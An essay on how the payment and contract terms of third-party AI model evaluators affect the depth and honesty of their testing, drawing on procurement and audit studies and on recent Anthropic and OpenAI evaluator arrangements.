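The evidence of efficiency is most convincing where the buyer kept control of what it was buying. French cities set the bus timetable, and Brazil kept public officials inside its private prisons. The savings had to come mainly from better management, because the buyer would have noticed many of the other ways to save. Florida could easily count the beds it paid for but had to wait years to learn whether a young offender would commit another crime, and the cheaper facilities did worse.

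Asking what a contractor can change without the buyer noticing is more useful than asking whether the whole service is complex. Running a city's buses is complicated, but the city can easily check whether they arrive. An AI evaluator could save money harmlessly by automating the set-up of its test environments, or it could save money by reading fewer transcripts, which would give the developer a worse evaluation.

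Partial monitoring can help, as when Minnesota's engineers checked materials at random, but it has to cover the part of the work that the contractor is tempted to cut. For example, an inspector who only counted a road crew's hours would learn little about the quality of the concrete.

### The buyer's own staff

Writing a good specification and checking the work both take time. *Contracting Officer Workload and Contractual Terms* (Warren and Huff, 2012), a study for the Naval Postgraduate School, examined what happens when the officials who write contracts are short of time. US government spending on contracts rose from about $200 billion to more than $500 billion between fiscal years 2000 and 2010, but the number of contracting officers grew by only 34%.

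Warren and Huff studied staffing changes caused by retirements, which depend largely on pension rules. Simply comparing busy and quiet offices would be unreliable, because agencies may hire more officers when their purchases become harder. They used 150,000 contracts from 85 civilian offices over 11 years. A 10% increase in officers raised the share of contracts open to full competition by about 4 percentage points, from a base of around 40%. Busier officers wrote contracts that needed more renegotiation and cost more in total.

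Busier civilian officers also wrote fewer fixed-price contracts, as Bajari and Tadelis would predict for buyers with no time to write a complete specification. But a 10% increase in the number of officers raised the share of fixed-price contracts by only about 1 percentage point, from a base of 85%, and the estimate based on retirements was too imprecise to rule out no effect. In a separate sample of 4.6 million defence contracts, busier officers wrote more fixed-price contracts. Their contracts also had more renegotiation and higher spending, so the harm from overwork seems more consistent than its effect on contract form.

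The current US preference for fixed prices could push busy civilian officials in the same direction as the defence officers, because they don't have to justify a fixed price in writing, even when the specification is vague. An AI developer may be short of time too, since the engineers who could best specify an evaluation, or notice a superficial one, are probably busiest in the weeks before a release.

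Buyers with little time may also invite fewer bids, but few bids do not necessarily mean a bad price. *Winning by Default* (Kang and Miller, 2021) studied 6,981 federal contracts for information technology and telecommunications. The contracts had an average final price of about $364,000 and drew an average of only 1.6 bids. In the paper's model, the buyer negotiates terms that leave sellers little excess profit, so the buyer gains little by finding another seller. If buyers had to use auctions instead, they would seek an average of 4.3 bids. Administrative costs and corruption explained very little of the shortage of bids.

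The sellers in this market also had similar costs. Kang and Miller estimate that an average job would cost a low-cost seller about $361,000 and a high-cost seller only about $41,000 more. AI evaluators may also have similar costs but differ greatly in how well they search, in which case choosing on price alone would miss the more important difference.

Some freedom to choose a trusted evaluator could therefore be valuable. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* points out that strict auction rules can stop officials from building productive relationships with good suppliers. The same rules may fail to prevent corruption if nobody checks the work afterwards, because a supplier can win fairly and then bribe an official to accept worse work. A developer that wants a clean report would accept a shallow search without a bribe. It could invite several bids, choose the cheapest evaluator,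 and not ask how the evaluator planned to do the work for that price.

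## What happens when the service bought is an inspection?

An inspector sells a finding about someone else's factory, accounts or product, and the buyer rarely has another way to learn it. That makes inspection the closest comparison for AI evaluation. Unlike road building, inspection can fail through a shallow search, which misses what a thorough one would have found, or through a softened report, which leaves out or plays down what a proper search found.

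An evaluator that stops testing early can look the same from outside as one that withholds findings. In the worked example, an evaluator that stops at 400 hours finds 121 of the 200 faulty models and reports them all. One that works the full 1,000 hours finds 180, and if it withholds 59, it also reports 121. In both cases, a null result leaves a 9.0% risk that the model is faulty. But the motives differ. Under a fixed price, stopping early saves the evaluator $200 an hour, whatever the client wants to hear. Withholding findings saves nothing on testing and benefits the evaluator only if someone would rather not know about the faults.

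### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the report to the plant and the state's pollution control board. The board, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable, even though an auditor can lose its certificate for a false report and may not audit the same plant for more than three years running. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000.

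*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the board on all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. About half, chosen at random, kept hiring their own auditors. For the others, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid it from a central pool. The fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the sampling and leave a modest profit. Engineering colleges that did not compete for this work made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spot, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

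Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the ordinary plants without warning the auditors. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

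A back-check cannot show whether an auditor altered a reading or never took one, but two signs suggest that many auditors took none. The price of an audit was too low to pay for the sampling, and the back-checks found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported. An auditor who had measured a very clean chimney would have had every reason to report it, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a narrow pass by default. Auditors probably invented many of the false readings without measuring anything. The low price would explain why these auditors did not measure, and they would have reported passes because the plants chose their own auditors.

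The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more violations at the plants in the reformed scheme, so the change did not come from better auditors. Some false reporting continued. In the reformed scheme, 39% of auditors' particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks at those plants.

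Plants in the reformed scheme also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants had made the cuts. They had the most to fear, since the board seldom ordered closures or cut off utilities for small violations. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reforms at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

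### Which of the Gujarat reforms worked?

Random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the back-checks all began together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some would have worked alone. An auditor with a higher fee and no supervision could take the extra money without auditing any better, and one who faced back-checks but was still chosen by the plant would gain from a reputation for leniency.

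The accuracy bonus came later, which gives some evidence about its separate effect. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000. When the bonus began, reported pollution in the reformed scheme rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary plants, after falling through the first year. But every auditor in the scheme became eligible at the same time, so there was no group within the scheme without the bonus for comparison. The researchers also showed each auditor how its first-year readings had scored, and the feedback alone might have changed behaviour.

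Neither the fee nor the bonus seems to have been enough by itself to make auditors work honestly. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the sampling properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while average pay rose by only 21,000. An auditor that invented its readings would have saved the 26,000 and lost at most 17,500 in bonus. These are averages, and honest work did pay better for some auditors. The rest may have feared losing their certificates or their place in the scheme. Tentative evidence also suggests that, when they had no bonus to earn, auditors became more accurate at ordinary plants after a recent back-check there.

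The form of contract hardly changed, since auditors in both groups worked for a set sum and so had a cost share of 1 throughout. The experiment therefore cannot show whether cost-plus would have worked better. But it shows that inspectors on a fixed price can become much more honest when the price covers the work, the inspected party does not choose them and someone may repeat their measurements. A second team can repeat a chimney reading in a day, whereas repeating an open-ended search for faults in an AI model may cost as much as the original search.

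### Audit steps that nobody performed

Financial auditors check a company's accounts and give an opinion on whether they are fair. Their firms usually give staff a time budget, and staff sign the working papers as they complete each step. When time is short, they may sign for a step they have not finished, which accountants call premature sign-off. Or they may do the work but leave some of the hours off their timesheets. That does not harm this year's audit, but it makes the budget look adequate, so next year's may be just as tight.

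Raghunathan (1991), in *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures*, surveyed staff at the eight largest American accounting firms and concluded that premature sign-off was not uncommon but did not seem to be frequent. Willett and Page, in *A survey of time budget pressure and irregular auditing practices*, found an appreciable rate of similar shortcuts among newly qualified accountants in England and Wales, when competition and recession were pushing firms to cut chargeable hours. Both surveys depend on what auditors will admit, so the true rates could be higher.

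Premature sign-off combines a shallow search with a false record. An AI evaluator on a fixed-price contract can stop early without lying, but an auditor has to document the required steps, so skipping one means signing for work that was not done. Professional standards therefore provide some of the deterrent that timesheets provide under a cost-plus contract. AI evaluation has few such standards yet, and Brundage and colleagues describe even those for how companies should work with outside assessors as nascent. Compulsory steps would also cover only the tests that someone thought of in advance, and the surveys suggest that having to sign does not stop everyone from skipping steps.

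### What happens when someone checks the auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of American listed companies, reviews a selection of audits each year. Its most widely quoted figure is the share of these in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, explains in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that such a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong, and that the selected audits may not be typical.

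Even so, the shortfalls are common. Inspectors found them in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). The four largest firms had lower rates, at 26% and 20%. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports that their rate fell to 8% in 2025, while the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were at 34% and 33%. Inspectors faulted 66% of audits of brokerage firms in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

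CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions the fall from 20% to 8%, putting the odds of so large an improvement by chance at 1 in 14,000. It notes that the government had recently cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members, and suggests, while admitting that this is speculation, that the board may have removed findings its inspectors had proposed. However, the four firms' rate was only 12% in 2020, so 8% is less extraordinary than it looks beside the figures since 2022. If the board did remove findings, the auditors' shallow searches continued, and the published rate fell just as it would have if the audits had improved.

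The Pentagon's experience comes closer to a check on null results. To clear a backlog, Congress required the department to hire private firms to audit its contractors' costs. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Incurred Cost Audits Performed by Non‑Federal Auditors* (2025) re-examined 16 of these audits, concentrating on those that had examined large costs and questioned little. It reported that 11 broke auditing standards and that eight lacked enough evidence for their conclusions. The Pentagon's own audit agency, which oversaw the private firms' work, disagreed with the inspector general's recommendations. GAO reviewed the same programme but did not assess who was right. Because the 16 audits were chosen deliberately, they are weak evidence about the other 470 or so. They do suggest that a qualified firm's clean report can rest on thin evidence, and that a buyer can accept it without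 noticing.

### Fixed fees, competition and cheap audits

Few studies of inspection compare forms of contract directly. American states, cities and other bodies that receive federal money must have their use of it audited, and they usually hire private accountants to do this. *Auditor Tenure, Fixed Fee Contracts, and the Supply of Substandard Single Audits* (Copley and Doucet, 1993) used quality ratings from federal inspectors, who had read both the audit reports and the working papers behind them. Violations of professional standards were more common under fixed-fee contracts, and significantly less common when the contract gave the buyer a remedy for substandard work.

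This is close to what theory predicts for AI evaluators, and it comes from auditing, where effort is hidden in the same way. But it is a correlation, and the fixed fee may not have caused the violations. An official who wants the cheapest acceptable audit may both insist on a fixed fee and pick a careless firm. Remedies may likewise be a sign of a careful buyer. They would also do little without inspectors to read the working papers, because someone has to detect a shortfall before anyone can enforce a penalty for it.

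The buyer's care in hiring an auditor seems to matter a good deal. GAO's *CPA Audit Quality* (1986) found that 34% of audits of this kind fell short of professional standards, mostly because the auditors did too little work or recorded too little evidence of it. For the follow-up, *CPA Audit Quality* (1987), GAO surveyed 210 of the bodies that bought the audits, and about 70% replied. It then compared how each had chosen its auditor with the quality of the audit. Buyers that considered at least two firms, explained clearly what they wanted, judged technical skill and signed a proper written agreement received unacceptable audits 17% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. The less careful buyers were therefore almost three times as likely to get an unacceptable audit. GAO's summary instead describes the careful buyers as almost three times as likely to get an acceptable one, but those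 figures are 83% and 54%, which makes them about one and a half times as likely.

GAO accepted an audit only if the auditor had done and documented substantially all of the required work in every part and had reported any serious problems found. Its figures therefore combine auditors who searched too little with auditors who played down what they found, and a buyer cannot tell from them which failing a better contract would reduce.

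It is less clear that cheap audits are bad. Researchers usually estimate the expected fee for a client of a given size and risk, then test whether audits that cost more are better. *Do Clients Get What They Pay For* (2018) calls the results mixed. Lobo and Zhao (2013) found that clients who paid more than expected had to correct their accounts less often, after adjusting for the initial risk of error, but other studies have reached different conclusions. A higher fee can pay for more hours, but it can also reflect a client who is difficult or negotiates poorly. Studies that find no harm from low fees are therefore only weak evidence that a shorter search is harmless.

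Hours worked are a better measure of effort. In *Audit Effort and Earnings Management* (2008), Constantinos Caramanis and Clive Lennox used records of the hours worked on 9,738 audits in Greece. Where auditors had worked fewer hours, companies were more likely to have adjusted their accounts to raise reported profit, and by larger amounts. The hours were not assigned at random, but this is a more direct sign that less auditing leaves more of these adjustments uncorrected.

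Auditors also cut their prices to win new clients. Daniel Simon and Jere Francis, in *The Effects of Auditor Change on Audit Fees* (1988), estimated an average discount of 24% in the first year. Linda DeAngelo argued in 1981 that a low opening bid need not lead to a shallow search. In DeAngelo's model, auditors bid low because they expect to profit from the same client in later years, and that future profit, not the discount, threatens their independence. If the invented evaluator offered 24% off its $220,000 price and did the whole job, it would lose $32,800. It would need two more jobs at the normal price to recover the loss, which would give it a good reason to avoid upsetting the client until then.

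### When the customer wants to pass

Competition was associated with better audits in GAO's study, but with worse inspections in car emissions testing. Thomas Hubbard's *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2002) studied private garages that test cars for the state of California, and found that drivers were about 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed them than to one that had failed them. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel, examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 sites in New York State. Garages with more rivals nearby were more likely to pass a car, and more likely to lose the customers they failed.

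Local officials who seek a second bid for an audit probably want one that federal inspectors will accept, whereas most drivers want a certificate. Competition makes sellers more responsive to the customer in both cases, but that helps only if the customer wants the truth. A developer that would prefer a clean report before a launch is more like the driver.

New York also limits what garages may charge for the test, so they cannot compete much on price and compete on leniency instead. Gujarat's reformed scheme also set the fee, but the plants could not choose their auditors. A regulated fee without the other reforms is therefore unlikely to have produced Gujarat's results.

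Factory inspections for international brands show signs of both failures. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had less training, when one of them had audited the factory before, and when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the brand. Poor training probably leads auditors to miss problems, while payment by the supplier seems more likely to affect what they write down. The researchers had no back-checks of actual conditions, so they could not test these explanations.

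A product certifier can comply fully with the rules while searching only shallowly. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, and hundreds of thousands of women around the world received its implants. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system. According to a 2017 judgment of the European Court of Justice, TÜV made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008 but never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. The purchase records could have shown that PIP was not buying enough of the approved gel. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

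The court held that European law did not generally require certifiers to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, though they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. A Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent, while TÜV maintained that PIP had deceived it. On either account, the inspectors could have missed the wrong silicone because they looked where PIP expected them to look. A different form of payment would not have helped much if it had bought more hours of the same announced visits.

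### What the form of contract can change

Except for Copley and Doucet's study, these cases reveal little about contract form directly, because they vary who chooses the inspector, who pays and who checks. The worked example can separate the effects. Suppose, as before, that reporting a serious fault costs the evaluator $500,000 in future profit from a displeased developer. Leave aside its conscience and its reputation with other clients, which would pull the other way. A full search finds a fault in 18% of models and a 400-hour search in 12%, so the average gains per job are:

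| Contract | Saved on testing by stopping at 400 hours | Lost business avoided by stopping at 400 hours | Lost business avoided by searching fully and hiding any fault |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed price | $120,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Incentive, 25% cost share | $30,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Cost-plus, fixed fee | $0 | $30,000 | $90,000 |
| Labour-hour at $220 | −$12,000 | $30,000 | $90,000 |

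Only the evaluator's savings on testing depend on the contract. Moving from a fixed price to cost-plus removes its $120,000 incentive to stop early, but not its $90,000 incentive to hide a fault. Paying the evaluator from a pool, so that it does not depend on the developer for work, could remove the incentive to hide a fault but would not change the incentive to stop early.

The middle column shows that the two problems are related. An evaluator that would never hide a fault can still avoid losing business by not looking for one, so a developer that dislikes bad news can get a shallow search even when it pays for every hour. At the hourly rate, the evaluator gives up $12,000 by stopping at 400 hours but avoids $30,000 in lost business, leaving it $18,000 ahead.

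## Who pays AI evaluators now, and who should?

Several of the best-known AI evaluators take no fee from the developers whose models they test. This removes one reason to please the developer but leaves others. Developers supply unpaid evaluators with computing power, office space and access to unreleased models, and can decide not to invite them back. Other evaluators do receive fees, mostly on terms that are not public.

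### How much testing outsiders do

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, leaving about two external evaluations per card. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from a developer they help to evaluate.

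A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports these outside evaluations. Funding is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce, but this is a weak test because foundations specialise rather than give at random. The concentration still matters because an evaluator that lost a major funder would have few others to turn to. The funding map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, and it counts evaluations rather than hours, so a rerun of a standard benchmark counts as much as a month of red-teaming.

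### Anthropic's evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to using embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. The first it named was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes work led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, including red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

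The $1 billion is a five-year total, not a contract price. Spread evenly, it would buy about 900 evaluations a year at the $220,000 price in the worked example, so much of it will presumably go on staff, training and tools. Neither the fee for any particular evaluation nor the form of contract appears to be public, so an outsider cannot tell whether Accenture would gain or lose by cutting a search short.

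Anthropic funds the work directly. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its Claude models.

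This other business could matter more than the evaluation fee. Accenture takes in roughly $70 billion a year, so losing all its evaluation work for Anthropic would barely affect it. But suppose, to invent a figure, that Accenture makes $50 million a year in profit from selling services built on Claude, and that a harsh report would raise the chance of losing a year of that profit by one percentage point. The expected loss would be $500,000, the same as the cost of displeasing a client in the earlier examples.

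Accenture also has a stake in future sales, because it can recover its own investment only if Anthropic and other developers keep buying evaluations. In DeAngelo's model of auditing, such future profit is the threat to independence.

Anthropic does not pay METR for its evaluations. In October 2026 it gave six METR staff employee-like access, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it also supplied them with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator, and states that independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably large enough not to depend on Anthropic financially, but its operational independence is more doubtful because thousands of its staff work on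 Claude.

### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published unusually detailed terms for its six-week pilot with OpenAI. Transluce takes no payment, while OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and a temporary workspace. OpenAI also approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

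OpenAI reimburses Transluce's computing costs in full, but Transluce pays all of its own staff costs. Running a test another thousand times therefore costs Transluce nothing, while another week of reading transcripts comes out of its own budget. This gives Transluce a financial reason to use computing freely and economise on expert attention, the part of the search that is hardest to check. The incentive may be weaker for Transluce than for most evaluators because it makes its own software for analysing what AI agents do, and because its staff will be on site for the full six weeks anyway.

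Six people working full-time for four months on Apollo Research's pilot would supply about 3,840 hours, nearly four times as many as in the worked example. At $200 an hour, their time would cost $768,000. OpenAI promises the tools and computing that Apollo needs, but there appears to be no public information on who pays for their time.

Goodfire's role is different. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz comments that this looks a lot like contract work. If so, it is less troubling for OpenAI to pay for it, because a developer that wants to fix its model gains nothing from a false null result. But a public reader looking for assurance should give the work less weight.

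The table sets out what is known about money and other support.

| Evaluator | Developer | Fee for the evaluation | Other support or business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic pays; amount and form apparently not public | Large commercial partnership |
| METR | Anthropic | None | Equipment, workspace, internal tools |
| METR | OpenAI | None | Access to a large training run and its monitoring records |
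| Transluce | OpenAI | None | Computing, devices, workspace |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Apparently not public | Tools, computing, access to models and staff |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Apparently not public | Works with OpenAI's researchers |

The terms are clearest when the developer pays no fee. When developers do pay, the contract form is not public, so outsiders cannot use these deals to study how payment affects effort.

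### Government purchases

Government bodies also evaluate models, partly with their own staff. AISI does much of its testing in-house with public money, so it has no developer's fee to protect. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers.

Governments also buy outside help. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, in six lots covering subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A public tender like this discloses the budget and subject before the work begins, which most private contracts don't. But the budget alone doesn't determine how much searching the contractor does, because a contractor with €1 million might spend it on a few senior experts, a large team of junior ones or software.

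### Donations from inside the industry

An evaluator that refuses fees needs other funding, and much of the money available to AI safety groups comes from people who work in AI. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of the organization's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were all unrestricted donations, and none came from the companies themselves.

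An employee who donates has no obvious way to demand a clean report, and a donor to Transluce may well want it to find faults. But the donations still make Transluce's revenue depend on how well the industry does. If Anthropic's shares lost half their value and its employees' donations fell in proportion, Transluce would lose 16% of its revenue, even though it holds no Anthropic equity. Transluce is also assessing OpenAI while receiving five times as much from the employees of OpenAI's rival, so any bias could make it too harsh on OpenAI rather than too lenient.

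The disclosed 38% is an incomplete measure of this dependence because Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave the money. A founder who left a month before donating would not count, and neither would an outside investor in the same company.

Transluce's policy allows it to sell evaluations to developers if both sides disclose the payment. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy in November 2026. Transluce also recuses anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

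METR likewise takes donations from individual employees of AI companies, but not from senior decision-makers, and it requires such gifts to make up less than half of its funding. In an appeal for donations, METR acknowledged that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". It cited free access to models as another example of such incentives, since several developers provide this access for METR's general research even when it is not evaluating their models.

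METR also explained in the appeal that it needs so much money because it competes with AI companies for researchers, whose pay has risen steeply. An evaluator that cannot match those salaries may have too few experts for a thorough search, even if its funding is independent.

### Future access as payment

Access to an unreleased model lets an evaluator publish research that nobody else can do, which brings in donations, staff and influence. A developer that controls access can therefore reward or punish an evaluator without paying it anything.

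Suppose access to one developer's models brings an unpaid evaluator $1 million a year in donations. If it publishes a mild report, it has a 90% chance of being invited back next year, but if it reports a serious fault, the chance falls to 40%. Reporting the fault therefore costs it an expected $500,000, as much as displeasing a paying client did in the earlier examples, so it has the same reasons to stop early or hide what it found.

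The developer can cause this without threatening anyone, just by leaving the next invitation undecided. Transluce's six weeks begin in early December 2026 and end around mid-January. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. They may therefore be negotiating that access while Transluce is writing its first report.

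Evaluators can weaken a developer's leverage over them by disclosing how the developer uses it. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. Apollo Research's agreement lets it explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

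Evaluators do seem to use these rights. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. METR disclosed that Anthropic's redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Both organisations criticised a developer while they still had something to lose. But an evaluator that complains openly about access can still quietly decide not to follow up an odd result.

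Access also limits what an honest evaluator can do in the time it has. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-level access in September, but researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged that the programme fell far short of that. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

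### What counts as independence?

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published its own conditions in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on the day that Anthropic announced the Accenture deal. More than 100 people signed it. They want evaluators to have full control over what they publish, and not to be owned by AI companies or have other significant commercial business with them. They also want evaluators to have as much access as highly privileged employees, and protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.

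Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business. Financial auditing suggests why that condition exists. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many non-audit services to the companies they audit. Research on whether selling these services compromises auditors is mixed. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found in 2002 that companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors managed their reported earnings more aggressively. In the same year, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found no link between non-audit fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail.

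The signatories cite AEF-1, a standard from the same forum, as an example of how to apply such conditions. It bars the developer from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and requires the evaluator to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts. METR, SecureBio and Transluce are among its early adopters.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the forum's members are too close to the industry to meet their own standard. In this account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would regard a group that assessed oil companies with funding from a charity that had similar ties to BP and Shell. METR's own policy includes a similar test, which is whether a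 reasonable outsider who knew every potential conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

People involved in the forum responded by directing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. The result was a second critique, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, which identifies several gaps in the standard:

- AEF-1 asks whether evaluation staff work for the developer at the same time, but not whether they recently left it or are discussing a job there. METR's assessment of Anthropic involved one evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.
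- It bars control by the developer under evaluation, but not expressly by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the work.
- It cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation.

The criticism about recent employment is hard to rebut. Scientific journals commonly ask about competing interests from the past few years, and *PNAS* goes back 48 months. Evaluators could easily disclose the same information. A ban on recent employees would make hiring harder, because METR needs people with skills that AI companies also want, and it would exclude people who may know where to look for faults because they have worked on a developer's systems. The Goodfire case shows a possible conflict of interest, but there is no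 evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Some evaluators go further than the clause Bak-Coleman criticises. Transluce, for example, promises to disclose funding from a developer's immediate competitors and their employees.

Disclosure cannot fully answer Bak-Coleman's broader argument, which concerns trust as well as actual influence. Disclosure can even backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. The effect may be weaker for AI evaluators, who have lasting reputations and expert readers, but disclosure does not remove the conflict.

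### Should the developer pay?

A developer has the money, controls the model and can fix whatever the evaluator finds. If it wants to know about faults, paying an evaluator directly is simple and quick. Direct payment becomes a problem when the developer also wants a clean report to show governments, customers or investors.

Bond ratings provide some unusually direct evidence of what happens when the party under examination starts to pay. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The increase came in bonds where it stood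 to earn higher fees or where the issuer's credit was weaker.

The study cannot show that the lower ratings were more accurate. It also measures only the ratings, not the work behind them, so it is better evidence that raters softened their reports than that they investigated less thoroughly. Still, the comparison with Moody's makes it hard to attribute the change to the economy or the quality of the bonds.

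Customers of AI companies could pay for evaluations instead, as investors once paid for ratings. But once one customer has bought a report, others can read it without paying. A common explanation for why rating agencies began charging issuers is that cheap photocopying made ratings easy to share. Safety evaluations would be even harder to sell to customers, because many of the people a dangerous model would harm are not customers.

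### A shared pool

Developers could pay into a common fund that chooses and pays the evaluators, much as in the Gujarat experiment with pollution audits. The cost need not be large; fifty evaluations a year would come to $11 million at the price in the worked example. The fund should probably charge developers according to their revenue or computing use, because a charge for each evaluation would give them a reason to submit fewer models.

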